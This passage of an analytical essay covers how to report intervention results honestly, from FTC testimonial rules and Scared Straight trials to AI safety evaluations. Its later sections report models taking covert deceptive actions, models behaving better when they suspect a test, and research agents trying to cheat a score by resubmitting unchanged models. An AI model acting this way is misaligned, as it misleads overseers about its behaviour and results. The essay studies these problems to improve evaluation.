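That answers the legal point but not what readers believe, and the industry was partly right about that. Of the people who read the 48–72 pound testimonials without a disclaimer, 69% told Hastak and Mazis that the advertisement suggested a loss of at least 48 pounds, but only 39% personally expected an average loss of at least 40. Readers evidently discounted what they read. But the dispute was about whether the phrase "results not typical" protects anyone, and adding it did not make readers discount the testimonials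 significantly more.

Some opponents said that bigger disclaimers would be enough. The FTC replied that the disclaimers in the booklet study were already larger than advertisers normally use. Others argued that the constitutional protection of free speech covered the testimonials because each one was true. According to the FTC, a true statement can still leave a false overall impression, and the guides call for an additional figure only where the advertisement would otherwise mislead. Advertisers who believe that a plain disclaimer prevents a false impression can test it on consumers.

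The objections about cost are closer to what a developer of safety measures might raise. Opponents said that no typical customer exists because results depend on how committed each customer is, and that a new company has too few customers to calculate a typical result. One association asked whether "typical customer" covers everyone who signed up or only those who finished.

The Commission answered that it had deliberately written "generally expected" instead of "average" so that advertisers could extrapolate from a sound clinical study of similar people. Advertisers could also show only customers from a defined group, such as people who had been members for at least a year, and give the figure for that group. A company without data could quote general praise that implies no particular result. The Commission saw no reason to let a new company use a testimonial to make a claim that it could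 not support if it made it directly. This last argument seems decisive, because the cost of finding out how often something works is a reason to say less about it and doesn't make an untested impression more accurate.

### The current rule

The text in force in June 2026 is section 255.2 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). The guides are the Commission's interpretation of a law against deceptive practices and have no separate legal force, so the Commission would still have to prove in court that an advertisement was deceptive. Section 255.2 separates two questions, which match the first two claims readers might take from the chatbot company's announcement.

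Under paragraph (a), readers will take a testimonial to mean that the product works, so the advertiser needs the same evidence as for a direct claim. Testimonials do not count as scientific evidence. Under paragraph (b), readers will probably take the customer's experience as what buyers generally achieve. If the advertiser can't support that, it should clearly state the generally expected performance in the circumstances shown, and must have evidence for that too. The 2023 revision added that this statement must not itself mislead and must change the overall impression enough to prevent deception.

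An advertiser must meet both requirements. In one of the official examples, customers report that their cholesterol fell by 120 and 130 points, and the advertisement truthfully adds that the product lowers cholesterol by an average of 15%. The advertisement is still deceptive unless the company can show that its product can lower cholesterol by 130 points.

Several other examples describe figures that are accurate and still mislead:

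- Heat-pump buyers report saving $100, $125 and $150 a month, when fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more. The seller discloses a typical saving, but calculated it in a warm region and advertises nationally.
- A weight-loss company gives a mean loss of 15 pounds, which a few exceptional customers have pulled up. The median customer, with half of the others above and half below, loses 8.
- A company states that most women lose between 10 and 50 pounds, a range too wide to tell anyone what to expect.
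- A programme reports a typical loss of 35 pounds among people who stay for six months, but only a fifth of those who start do so.

A developer testing a monitor on AI agents would repeat the last mistake if it calculated the success rate only from the tasks the agents finished.

One commenter wanted the Commission to accept the range of 10 to 50 pounds if an appreciable number of customers did lose 50. The Commission refused in the notice that introduced the revision, the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). It suggested that the company could instead state the generally expected result and the percentage of customers who lose 50 pounds or more. Readers would then know what usually happens and how unusual the featured customer is.

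### Examples that contradict a stated rate

The rule depends on readers using the figure. Exemplification research, which studies how individual cases in a news report shape readers' views of the whole issue, gives some reason to doubt that readers use it. The psychologist Dolf Zillmann and his colleagues led much of this work.

In *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), Rhonda Gibson and Zillmann had people read a magazine report on carjacking. The report made clear that carjackers rarely kill anyone, either with exact percentages or in vaguer words. Some versions described victims who had escaped with little or no injury, and others described victims who had died. People who read about deaths gave higher estimates of how often carjackings are fatal, and exact percentages did little to prevent this.

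The average stated in the weight-loss advertisement did better, possibly because it was a single short sentence in red that answered the exact question interviewers later asked. Readers of a news report have to find the relevant percentage in a longer text and may see no reason to remember it. If this explanation is right, a correct rate on page 40 of a system card will do little to counter a striking transcript on page 2.

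### What readers remember a day later

Hastak and Mazis questioned people within minutes, but readers of a safety report may not act on it for weeks. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann tested the effect of a delay. They asked participants to estimate how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each of several hypothetical products was positive. For one product, participants received a statistic about its reviews, and for another, a story describing a single reviewer's experience. The economists compared estimates made immediately with estimates made a day later.

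After a day, the average effect of a statistic on people's estimates had shrunk by 73%, while the effect of a story had shrunk by only 32%. Suppose a statistic initially moves a reader's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 10. At these rates, the statistic's effect falls to 5.4 points after a day and the story's to 6.8, so the story now has more influence despite starting with less. A statistic would have to start with about two and a half times the effect of a story to match it the next day.

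The economists attributed the difference to how people retrieve memories. When people are asked about a product, they more easily recall information that resembles the question. A story about a restaurant meal resembles a question about the restaurant, whereas a percentage could describe anything. Irrelevant memories that also resemble the question make the relevant one harder to recall, because they compete with it. A system card with dozens of similar percentages might create this sort of competition, although the economists did not test such documents.

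The main comparison also used stories and statistics about different products, so it does not show what people remember when a case and its success rate appear side by side in a report. They might remember the case and forget the rate, or recalling the case might help them recall the rate.

### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Reviews that combine studies comparing stories with statistics reach different conclusions about which is more persuasive. *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (Allen and Preiss, 1997) found statistics somewhat more persuasive. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs et al., 2015) found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard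 Facts* (Freling et al., 2020) concluded that the effect depends on emotional involvement. Stories tended to be more persuasive when the threat was severe or the subject was people's own health, and statistics when readers had less at stake.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes. Persuasion studies typically measure whether people agree with a message just after reading it. Exemplification studies measure people's estimates of how often something happens. Graeber and colleagues measured how much of an effect remained the next day. A statistic can be more persuasive than a vivid case at first yet retain less of its effect the next day, since people may find a number convincing and then forget it.

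The materials also differ. In a typical persuasion study, the story and the statistic support the same conclusion, and researchers ask which supports it better. Gibson and Zillmann made the examples conflict with the rate, as happens when a report features a rare success. The finding that statistics persuade people slightly better on average is therefore weak evidence that a table will prevent misunderstanding when it appears beside an unrepresentative case. The important outcome for such a report is the reader's estimate, when making a decision, of how often the intervention works. The conclusion of Freling and colleagues is a further reason for caution, because reports on AI safety often concern severe threats.

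### Printing a case with its rate

These findings favour a specific number over a general caution. Both FTC studies suggest that "results may vary" would have very little effect if the chatbot company printed it beside its quoted conversation. A statement such as "Of the 60 conversations that went wrong before retraining, 45 still go wrong, and this is one of the 15 that no longer do" should work better. It gives the usual outcome and the share of cases that match the featured one, as the Commission suggested for weight loss, and it is short enough to print next to the quotation.

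If readers' estimates follow the examples as well as the stated rate, as the exemplification research suggests, a report that prints one success and one failure may leave the impression that the intervention works half the time. Printing one repaired conversation and three unrepaired ones would match the actual proportion of 15 to 45. This takes more space, and it becomes impractical for rare outcomes, where one success might need 99 failures beside it. In that case the writer could build the rate into the account of the success, for instance by describing how testers went through three failures before they reached the conversation that they quote. Readers who remember the story might then remember the failures too. This is an inference from the work on memory, and Graeber and colleagues did not test it.

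None of these experiments tested readers of AI safety reports. Hastak and Mazis interviewed American shoppers more than 20 years ago, about products that many people already hoped would work. Researchers who read system cards for a living may be quicker to ask for the total number of cases when a report omits it. Legislators and journalists, who often read about the same cases in a summary, may respond more like the shoppers.

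A developer could inexpensively test how a showcase case affects readers' conclusions. It could give one group a draft with the case alone, a second group the case with a general caution, and a third the case with the rate of such successes. It could then ask all the readers, immediately and again a week later, how many of the 60 harmful conversations the retraining had repaired. Because the correct answer is known, the developer could measure how far each version misled its readers.

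## Measuring the typical effect of an intervention

Even an accurate success rate can overstate an intervention's effect. Suppose 60 of 100 teenagers in a crime-prevention programme stay out of trouble for the next year. If 55 of 100 similar teenagers stay out of trouble without the programme, it has added only 5 successes.

The share of successes due to the programme is then (0.60 − 0.55) / 0.60, or about 1 in 12. A journalist who interviews 12 of the successful teenagers will meet, on average, one whom the programme kept out of trouble and 11 who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. All 12 may sincerely credit the programme, since none can know what would have happened without it.

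This calculation assumes that the programme never turns a success into a failure. If it got 10 teenagers into trouble, it must have kept 15 others out of trouble for the total to reach 60 successes. It would then be responsible for a quarter of the successes, but the net gain would still be 5 in 100.

### People who would have improved anyway

Organisers who have no comparison group often compare participants' results before and after the programme. This tends to overstate the programme's effect, because people usually enter at a bad moment and would often improve without it. This kind of improvement is called regression to the mean. A group chosen for an extreme result tends to be closer to average the next time, because part of the extreme result was temporary.

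In a hypothetical town with 1,000 teenagers, half have a 10% chance of arrest in any three months and the other half have a 30% chance. The police arrest about 200 in the first three months, 50 from the low-risk half and 150 from the high-risk half. In the next three months, if nobody intervenes, they will arrest about 5 of those 50 and 45 of those 150 again. A programme that enrolled all 200 and had no effect could therefore report that 75% of them were not arrested again.

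Chatbot tests can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the company with the painkiller problem had rerun only the 60 conversations that ended badly. If each goes badly on three runs out of four, the count would fall to about 45 even without retraining. Running all 1,000 conversations both times avoids this, because some that went well the first time will go badly the second time, keeping the total for an unchanged chatbot near 60.

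Excluding dropouts can also inflate a success rate. Suppose that only 50 of the 100 teenagers finish the programme, and that 40 of them stay out of trouble, compared with 20 of the 50 who leave early. The organisers could report 80% success among finishers, 25 points above the comparison rate. But the teenagers who finished were probably less likely to get into trouble even without the programme. Counting everyone who started brings the rate back to 60% and the advantage to 5 points.

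An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the programme with everyone assigned to the comparison group, whether or not they attended. It doesn't help when researchers lose track of people. If 20 out of 100 people go missing, the true success rate could lie anywhere in a 20-point range, four times the 5-point effect in this example.

### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving aggressive presentations to visiting teenagers, hoping to frighten them out of crime. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1979 television documentary which reported that 16 of 17 delinquents (94%) stayed within the law for three months after their visit. The film also gave other success rates, between 80% and 90%. More than 30 places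 in the United States soon copied the programme. It was also very cheap, with a version in Maryland costing less than a dollar per participant.

The film gave no comparison rate, but the criminologist James Finckenauer supplied one in 1982. He randomly assigned 82 young people either to attend the New Jersey programme or not, and followed their court records for six months. Of those who attended, 41% committed new offences, compared with 11% of those who did not. Offences by those who attended were also more serious.

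The film's figures look unremarkable next to Finckenauer's comparison group. That group had no programme, and 89% of it stayed out of trouble for twice as long as the film's follow-up period. If 17 teenagers each have an 89% chance of staying out of trouble, there is about a 43% chance that at least 16 of them will. The teenagers in the film may have been at higher risk, since some of Finckenauer's were not delinquents. But without a comparison group, the film could not show that the visit had helped anyone.

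The trial was also seriously flawed because only eight of the 11 agencies that referred young people followed the random assignment correctly. If the other three tended to send their most troubled cases to the prison, the programme would have looked worse than it was. Finckenauer tried to correct for this and still found harm, but a correction can't fully replace random assignment, so the 30-point gap may overstate the harm.

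Petrosino and colleagues looked for every trial that had assigned young people to a prison visit or to no treatment, at random or by a similar procedure such as alternation. They found nine, published between 1967 and 1992. Six reported the percentages in this table:

| Trial | Young people | Measure | With prison visit | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | new court petition | 43% | 17% |
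| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | contact with police | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | new court case | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 | 160 | official delinquency | 36% and 39% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | new offence | 41% | 11% |
| California, 1983 | 108 | arrest | 81% | 67% |

Texas has two figures because one group only visited the prison and another also received counselling. A second Michigan trial, from 1979, found little difference in how many people reoffended, and trials in Kansas and Mississippi found no significant effect.

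The reviewers combined the results using odds ratios. The odds of reoffending are the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the programme group divided by the odds in the comparison group. A ratio above 1 means more reoffending in the programme group. Across the seven trials with usable data, the ratio was 1.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 2.62. The method for calculating such an interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If 30% of young people reoffend without a visit, a ratio of 1.72 means that about 42% reoffend with one.

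The 1.72 comes from a model that allows the true effect to differ between programmes. For a model that assumes a single common effect, the review reports 1.68 in its text and 1.64 in its chart, a negligible discrepancy. Leaving out Finckenauer's trial makes a larger difference, lowering the ratio to 1.47, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.11.

Without the New Jersey trial, the data are compatible with anything from almost no harm to a doubling of the odds. Only two of the seven trials found a significant increase, and most of the reports don't explain how the random assignment worked. The trials are strong evidence against a substantial benefit and somewhat weaker evidence of harm. The Campbell review concludes that such programmes are "likely to have a harmful effect". The Cochrane version, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino,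 Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2022), states that they increase delinquency, but Campbell's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

Missing participants affect two of the trials. The 1979 Michigan researchers excluded young people who never showed up, so nobody can tell whether the remaining groups were comparable. In Virginia, the results favoured the programme at nine and twelve months, but by then the researchers had lost 42% and 55% of their sample, respectively. Petrosino and colleagues used only the first follow-up in each trial, which avoids these losses but leaves the long-term effects uncertain.

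Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original documentary, objects that the trials are old and that the programmes have changed. Petrosino and colleagues reply that the results did not improve between 1967 and 1983. This doesn't show how a programme redesigned since then would perform, but its organisers would need a new trial before claiming that it works. A follow-up film in 1999 reported that 10 of 12 participants had stayed out of trouble for three months, again without a comparison group.

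The programmes also did well on measures other than crime. In Illinois, participants, parents and teachers unanimously supported the visits, even though participants were more likely than the comparison group to have contact with the police. In California, participants did better than the comparison group on all eight attitude measures, but the police arrested more of them. People can easily give sincere testimonials for a programme that makes its participants worse off.

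### How much chance could explain

The company's drop from 60 to 45 harmful replies is only 1.5 percentage points, so chance could account for much of it. Suppose first that the company had tested the old and new chatbots on two separate random samples of 1,000 conversations. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 + 0.045 × 0.955 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010,

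or 1 percentage point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed drop, from about −0.5 to 3.5 points. The retraining might therefore have slightly increased harmful replies, or it might have prevented more than twice as many as the company observed. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the retraining had no effect.

But the company ran the same 1,000 conversations twice. Some conversations are harder than others, and with separate samples one chatbot may get more of the hard ones by luck. Using the same conversations for both prevents this, so the formula for separate samples usually overstates the uncertainty. A paired analysis compares the two results for each conversation and counts those that changed. If b conversations fail only with the old chatbot and c fail only with the new one, out of n in total, the drop is (b − c) / n and its standard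 error is √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The totals of 60 and 45 fit each of these cases:

| Repaired | Spoiled | Drop in harmful replies | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 1.5 points | 0.7 to 2.3 points |
| 25 | 10 | 1.5 points | 0.3 to 2.7 points |
| 60 | 45 | 1.5 points | −0.5 to 3.5 points |

If the retraining made no difference, each conversation whose result changed would be as likely to have been repaired as spoiled, like a coin toss. The chance of 15 repairs and no spoiled conversations would then be 1 in 32,768. With 60 repairs and 45 spoiled conversations, the chance of at least that many repairs would be about 9%. The same totals can therefore be either strong or rather weak evidence that the retraining helped.

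These intervals also assume that the conversations are independent. If the company had written 100 scenarios and worded each one in ten ways, the ten versions of a scenario would tend to succeed or fail together, and the intervals would be too narrow.

### Steering vectors and effects that vary by input

An average can also hide the fact that an intervention helps in some cases and does harm in others. If a change raises a model's honesty score by 2 points on average, it may have raised the score of every answer by 2 points, or it may have raised 60% of the scores by 10 points and lowered the other 40% by 10.

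Steering vectors are a good example because researchers have examined their effects on individual inputs. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. To build a steering vector, researchers take pairs of prompts or answers that differ in one behaviour, such as flattering the user, record the difference in activations for each pair, and average these differences. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting it should make it rarer.

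*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured "steerability", meaning how strongly a vector shifts the model in the intended direction, for individual examples in 40 datasets. It also recorded the share of examples in each dataset that were "anti-steerable", where the vector pushed the model the wrong way. Datasets with very uneven results in one model tended to have uneven results in another, though the correlation was loose. This suggests that the unevenness comes partly from the examples.

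A possible explanation from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. In one experiment, the researcher built vectors from more and more pairs and compared each with a reference vector built from 500 pairs. In datasets where steering worked well, the vector generally stabilized after fewer pairs.

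Developers could easily check whether the pairs agree before relying on the vector, and treat disagreement as a warning. But the experiment compared whole datasets, so agreement can suggest only that a vector will be dependable on average. Developers still need to test individual requests to find the ones on which it will backfire.

### Anti-scheming training

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an intervention with an unusually large measured effect. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They treated these actions as a sign of scheming. OpenAI then trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting.

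| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | not specified | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The comparison is much closer than one between successive products, because it compares each model with a specially trained version of itself. The tests of covert action were also varied, with 26 evaluations that included more than 180 simulated environments, and different researchers built the tests and the training environments. A fall by a factor of about 30 across these tests is far too large to be sampling error.

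Still, OpenAI reports that "rare but serious failures remained". The announcement doesn't describe them, and an average of 0.4% shows little about where they occurred. If that figure is a simple average over the 26 evaluations, o3 might have misbehaved in 0.4% of runs in each evaluation, or in about 10% of runs in one and never in the other 25. Those two patterns would require quite different precautions.

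The larger difficulty is that models may recognise tests. OpenAI found that the trained models were more likely to reason that they were being evaluated. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such thoughts from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted them. The training may therefore have worked partly by making the models more likely to suspect a test.

In principle, suspicion could produce the whole effect. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 35% of runs, testers will measure a rate of 13%. If training raises that share to 98%, they will measure 0.4%, although the model still acts covertly in 20% of the runs where it suspects nothing. OpenAI claims only that awareness of testing could explain some of the reduction, and nothing in its results suggests a case this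 extreme, but the overall rates before and after training can't rule it out. It would be more informative to report both rates separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion.

In the chats, deception fell by slightly more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, which still left about one in seven deceptive. OpenAI selected these conversations to represent real use, where a model may have less reason to suspect a test. It warns that it measured the two kinds of test differently and doesn't fully understand why the improvement in chats was smaller. Even so, the chat result is probably a better guide to what the training would do for ordinary users than the thirtyfold reduction.

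### The best and the typical attempts of automated researchers

OpenAI's figures describe one training method. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on AI agents that devised and tested well over a thousand training methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score.

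The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closes. If a model is honest in 40% of cases before training and in 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if there was even one test it didn't improve.

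In the main run on deception, the best of more than 150 attempts closed 82% of the gap. Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that such a figure is "biased upwards", because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". These resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 attempts at cheating that the researchers identified among 1,601 methods.

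The usual remedy is to retest the winning method on a test that wasn't used to choose it. Chen and colleagues first used a separate benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. But they also used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they tested the chosen ones again with Petri. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

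For two kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues also ran this audit on lower-ranked methods. Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Lower scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile, near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
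| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A middling method did about as well as the winner. On deception it scored slightly better, though chance could easily explain the difference, and on prompt injection it improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. One possible reason is that the winner's original score was partly luck. Chen and colleagues suggest others, including that the small models can't become much safer with half an hour of training. They audited only four methods for each problem and treat the pattern as an open question.

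The middle of this ranking is better than the typical attempt, because the ranking left out every method that scored zero or failed a check on the model's other abilities. A positive score on the agents' own tests also did not guarantee an improvement, since the 1st-percentile method for deception had one and still left the model significantly worse in the audit than no training at all.

The check on other abilities could miss large drops, though a paired analysis could have reduced this problem. The researchers rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the untrained model's. The instruction-following test used 200 prompts, so a method could lower the score by 10 points and still pass. All ten winning methods passed despite lowering the score on that test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

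If the methods had no effect on instruction-following, ten drops out of ten would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. The ten results aren't fully independent, because they share the same prompts and some of the same models, but together they are strong evidence that the methods reduce instruction-following. Each model answered the same prompts before and after training, which would have allowed a prompt-by-prompt comparison. For example, if a model newly fails 30 of the 200 prompts and newly passes 10, the paired interval for the drop runs from about 4 to 16 points, which excludes zero.

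The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers experienced in AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems after working for up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, and at their usual pace they could have tested about 20 methods in that time.

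The scoring rule makes this disadvantage worse. Even a promising idea scores zero if it fails to improve one of the tests or damages the model's other abilities too much. An agent can see what went wrong and fix it on the next attempt, but a person with a single submission can't. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the check on abilities scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction.

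In its public announcement, Anthropic repeats the caution but also sets the agents' 85% on deception beside 20% for human researchers. The 85% averages the final results of several runs, and each result comes from the best method in its run. The 20% averages six human proposals, including the poor ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the best proposal closed between 60% and just over 70% of the gap, depending on whether "20%" refers to percentage points. Claude's advantage over the best human proposal is therefore much smaller than the difference between 85% and 20%.

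The result still matters to a laboratory deciding how to spend its money. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher, and a laboratory that can afford 150 attempts has good reason to use the best one once it has passed new tests. But to find out whether the agents have better ideas than people, researchers would have to compare the first attempts of both, or let the human researchers see their scores and try again as often as the agents did.

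## Interpreting results when failures are rare

Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in Anthropic's election test. A model that mishandles one such request in 1,000 would also get through 300 of them without a failure about three times out of four. A result with no failures therefore does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it can be used to calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

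### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the chance has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n.

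James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The bound is 1% for the 300 election requests and about 0.58% for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. A model with a 0.58% failure rate would fail about 5,800 times in a million uses.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gall bladder. None of the reports recorded an injury to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, because some surgeons had operated on so few patients. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to call an operation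 the method of choice based on one such report.

However, the bound is a poor estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make images clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. That is no reason to prefer the old agent, since 167 patients given it would probably have had no reactions either.

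Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the result with what doctors already know. Starting from the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, they estimate a risk of 0.022%. But with so little data, the answer depends heavily on the starting belief, and whoever analyses the result ought to tell readers so. In this example, several standard ways to represent having no prior information give upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

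### How far a clean result should shift opinion

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result on an AI safety test favours a safe model over a risky one. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and readers can check most of the calculations by hand.

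Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model responds harmfully at an elevated rate, such as 1% of prompts. Under the other, it does so at an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half the elevated one, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. For 520 prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio of the riskier hypothesis to the safer one is

(0.99 / 0.995)^520 ≈ 0.073.

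The clean result is therefore about 14 times as likely if the safer hypothesis is true as if the other is. A reader who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the safer one a probability of 93%. Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, and this result provides 3.78 bits.

The table gives Kaur's figures for a test of 520 prompts. Each percentage is the probability that the same reader should then assign to the safer hypothesis.

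| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the safer rate (93%) | 2.77 bits for the safer rate (87%) |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 1.88 bits for the safer rate (79%) | 0.88 bits for the safer rate (65%) |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.375 bits for the safer rate (56%) | 0.625 bits for the riskier rate (39%) |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.038 bits for the safer rate (51%) | 0.963 bits for the riskier rate (34%) |

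In the top row, even a test with one failure favours the lower failure rate. A model that fails on 1% of prompts should fail about five times in 520, and one that fails on 0.5% should fail two or three times, which is closer to one.

This makes one of Kaur's comparisons easy to misread. The introduction states that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results are good news at that rate, as Kaur explains later in the paper, so the comparison doesn't show that good news outweighs bad news. A clean result outweighs a failure that is bad news only when the riskier rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can produce the harmful response, whatever the rate.

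As harm becomes rarer, a clean result becomes weaker evidence of safety, because a risky model would usually pass too. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% gets through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time. The evidence is weak partly because the safer model in Kaur's comparison is only twice as safe. But even a model that never fails would be only 1.7 times as likely to pass as the risky one.

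Larger tests help, but the rarer the failures, the more prompts are needed. To shift the odds tenfold towards the safer hypothesis, a developer needs 458 prompts with no failures if the riskier rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The size of the shift to require depends on what is at stake. According to Kaur, a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should require a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 prompts with no failures at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

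Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, zero failures is the most reassuring result possible, so the number of prompts and the two failure rates being compared determine how reassuring a test can be. If a developer can run 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't double the odds when the riskier rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers worried about harms this rare should stop building bigger prompt sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

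The calculations assume that prompts are independent, which they often aren't. If testers write 25 versions of each request and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts are equivalent to about 150 independent ones by Kaur's approximation. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 2% instead of 0.58%.

Developers don't always publish enough detail to establish even the number of trials. For its Claude 2 model card, Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts, sampled five replies to each, and reported four cases (1.2% of prompts) in which the model did worse than a standard refusal. But users receive individual replies, and Kaur points out that readers can't calculate the rate per reply because the card does not give the number of bad replies among the 1,640 sampled.

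A test with no failures also bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two public prompt sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is partly because the test prompts are meant to imitate people with harmful aims, which most users don't have. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent attackers.

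### Tests that safe and unsafe models both pass

Kaur extends the argument to red-team exercises in which people adapt their attacks as they go. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often the red team breaks unsafe models and how often it breaks safe ones. In Kaur's invented figures, a skilled team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a new model, that result had a 10% chance if the model is unsafe and a 90% chance if it is safe, so it favours safety by a factor of nine. A fixed test comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

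Suppose the team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. A failed attack is then only 15 / 10 = 1.5 times as likely when the model is safe as when it is unsafe. If the team breaks both kinds equally often, the ratio is 1 and a failed attack is no evidence either way. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the attack success rate on safe models as well as unsafe ones.

Passing a test that nearly every model passes is little evidence that a model is safe. If 99% of safe models pass and so do 99% of unsafe ones, a pass doesn't change the odds that a model is safe. Repeating the test doesn't help, because each pass multiplies those odds by 1.

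A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 made an informal version of this argument, asking whether a deceptive model would have produced the same observations, since it might recognise the tests and behave well during them. The critic added that if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the procedure guarantees a pass.

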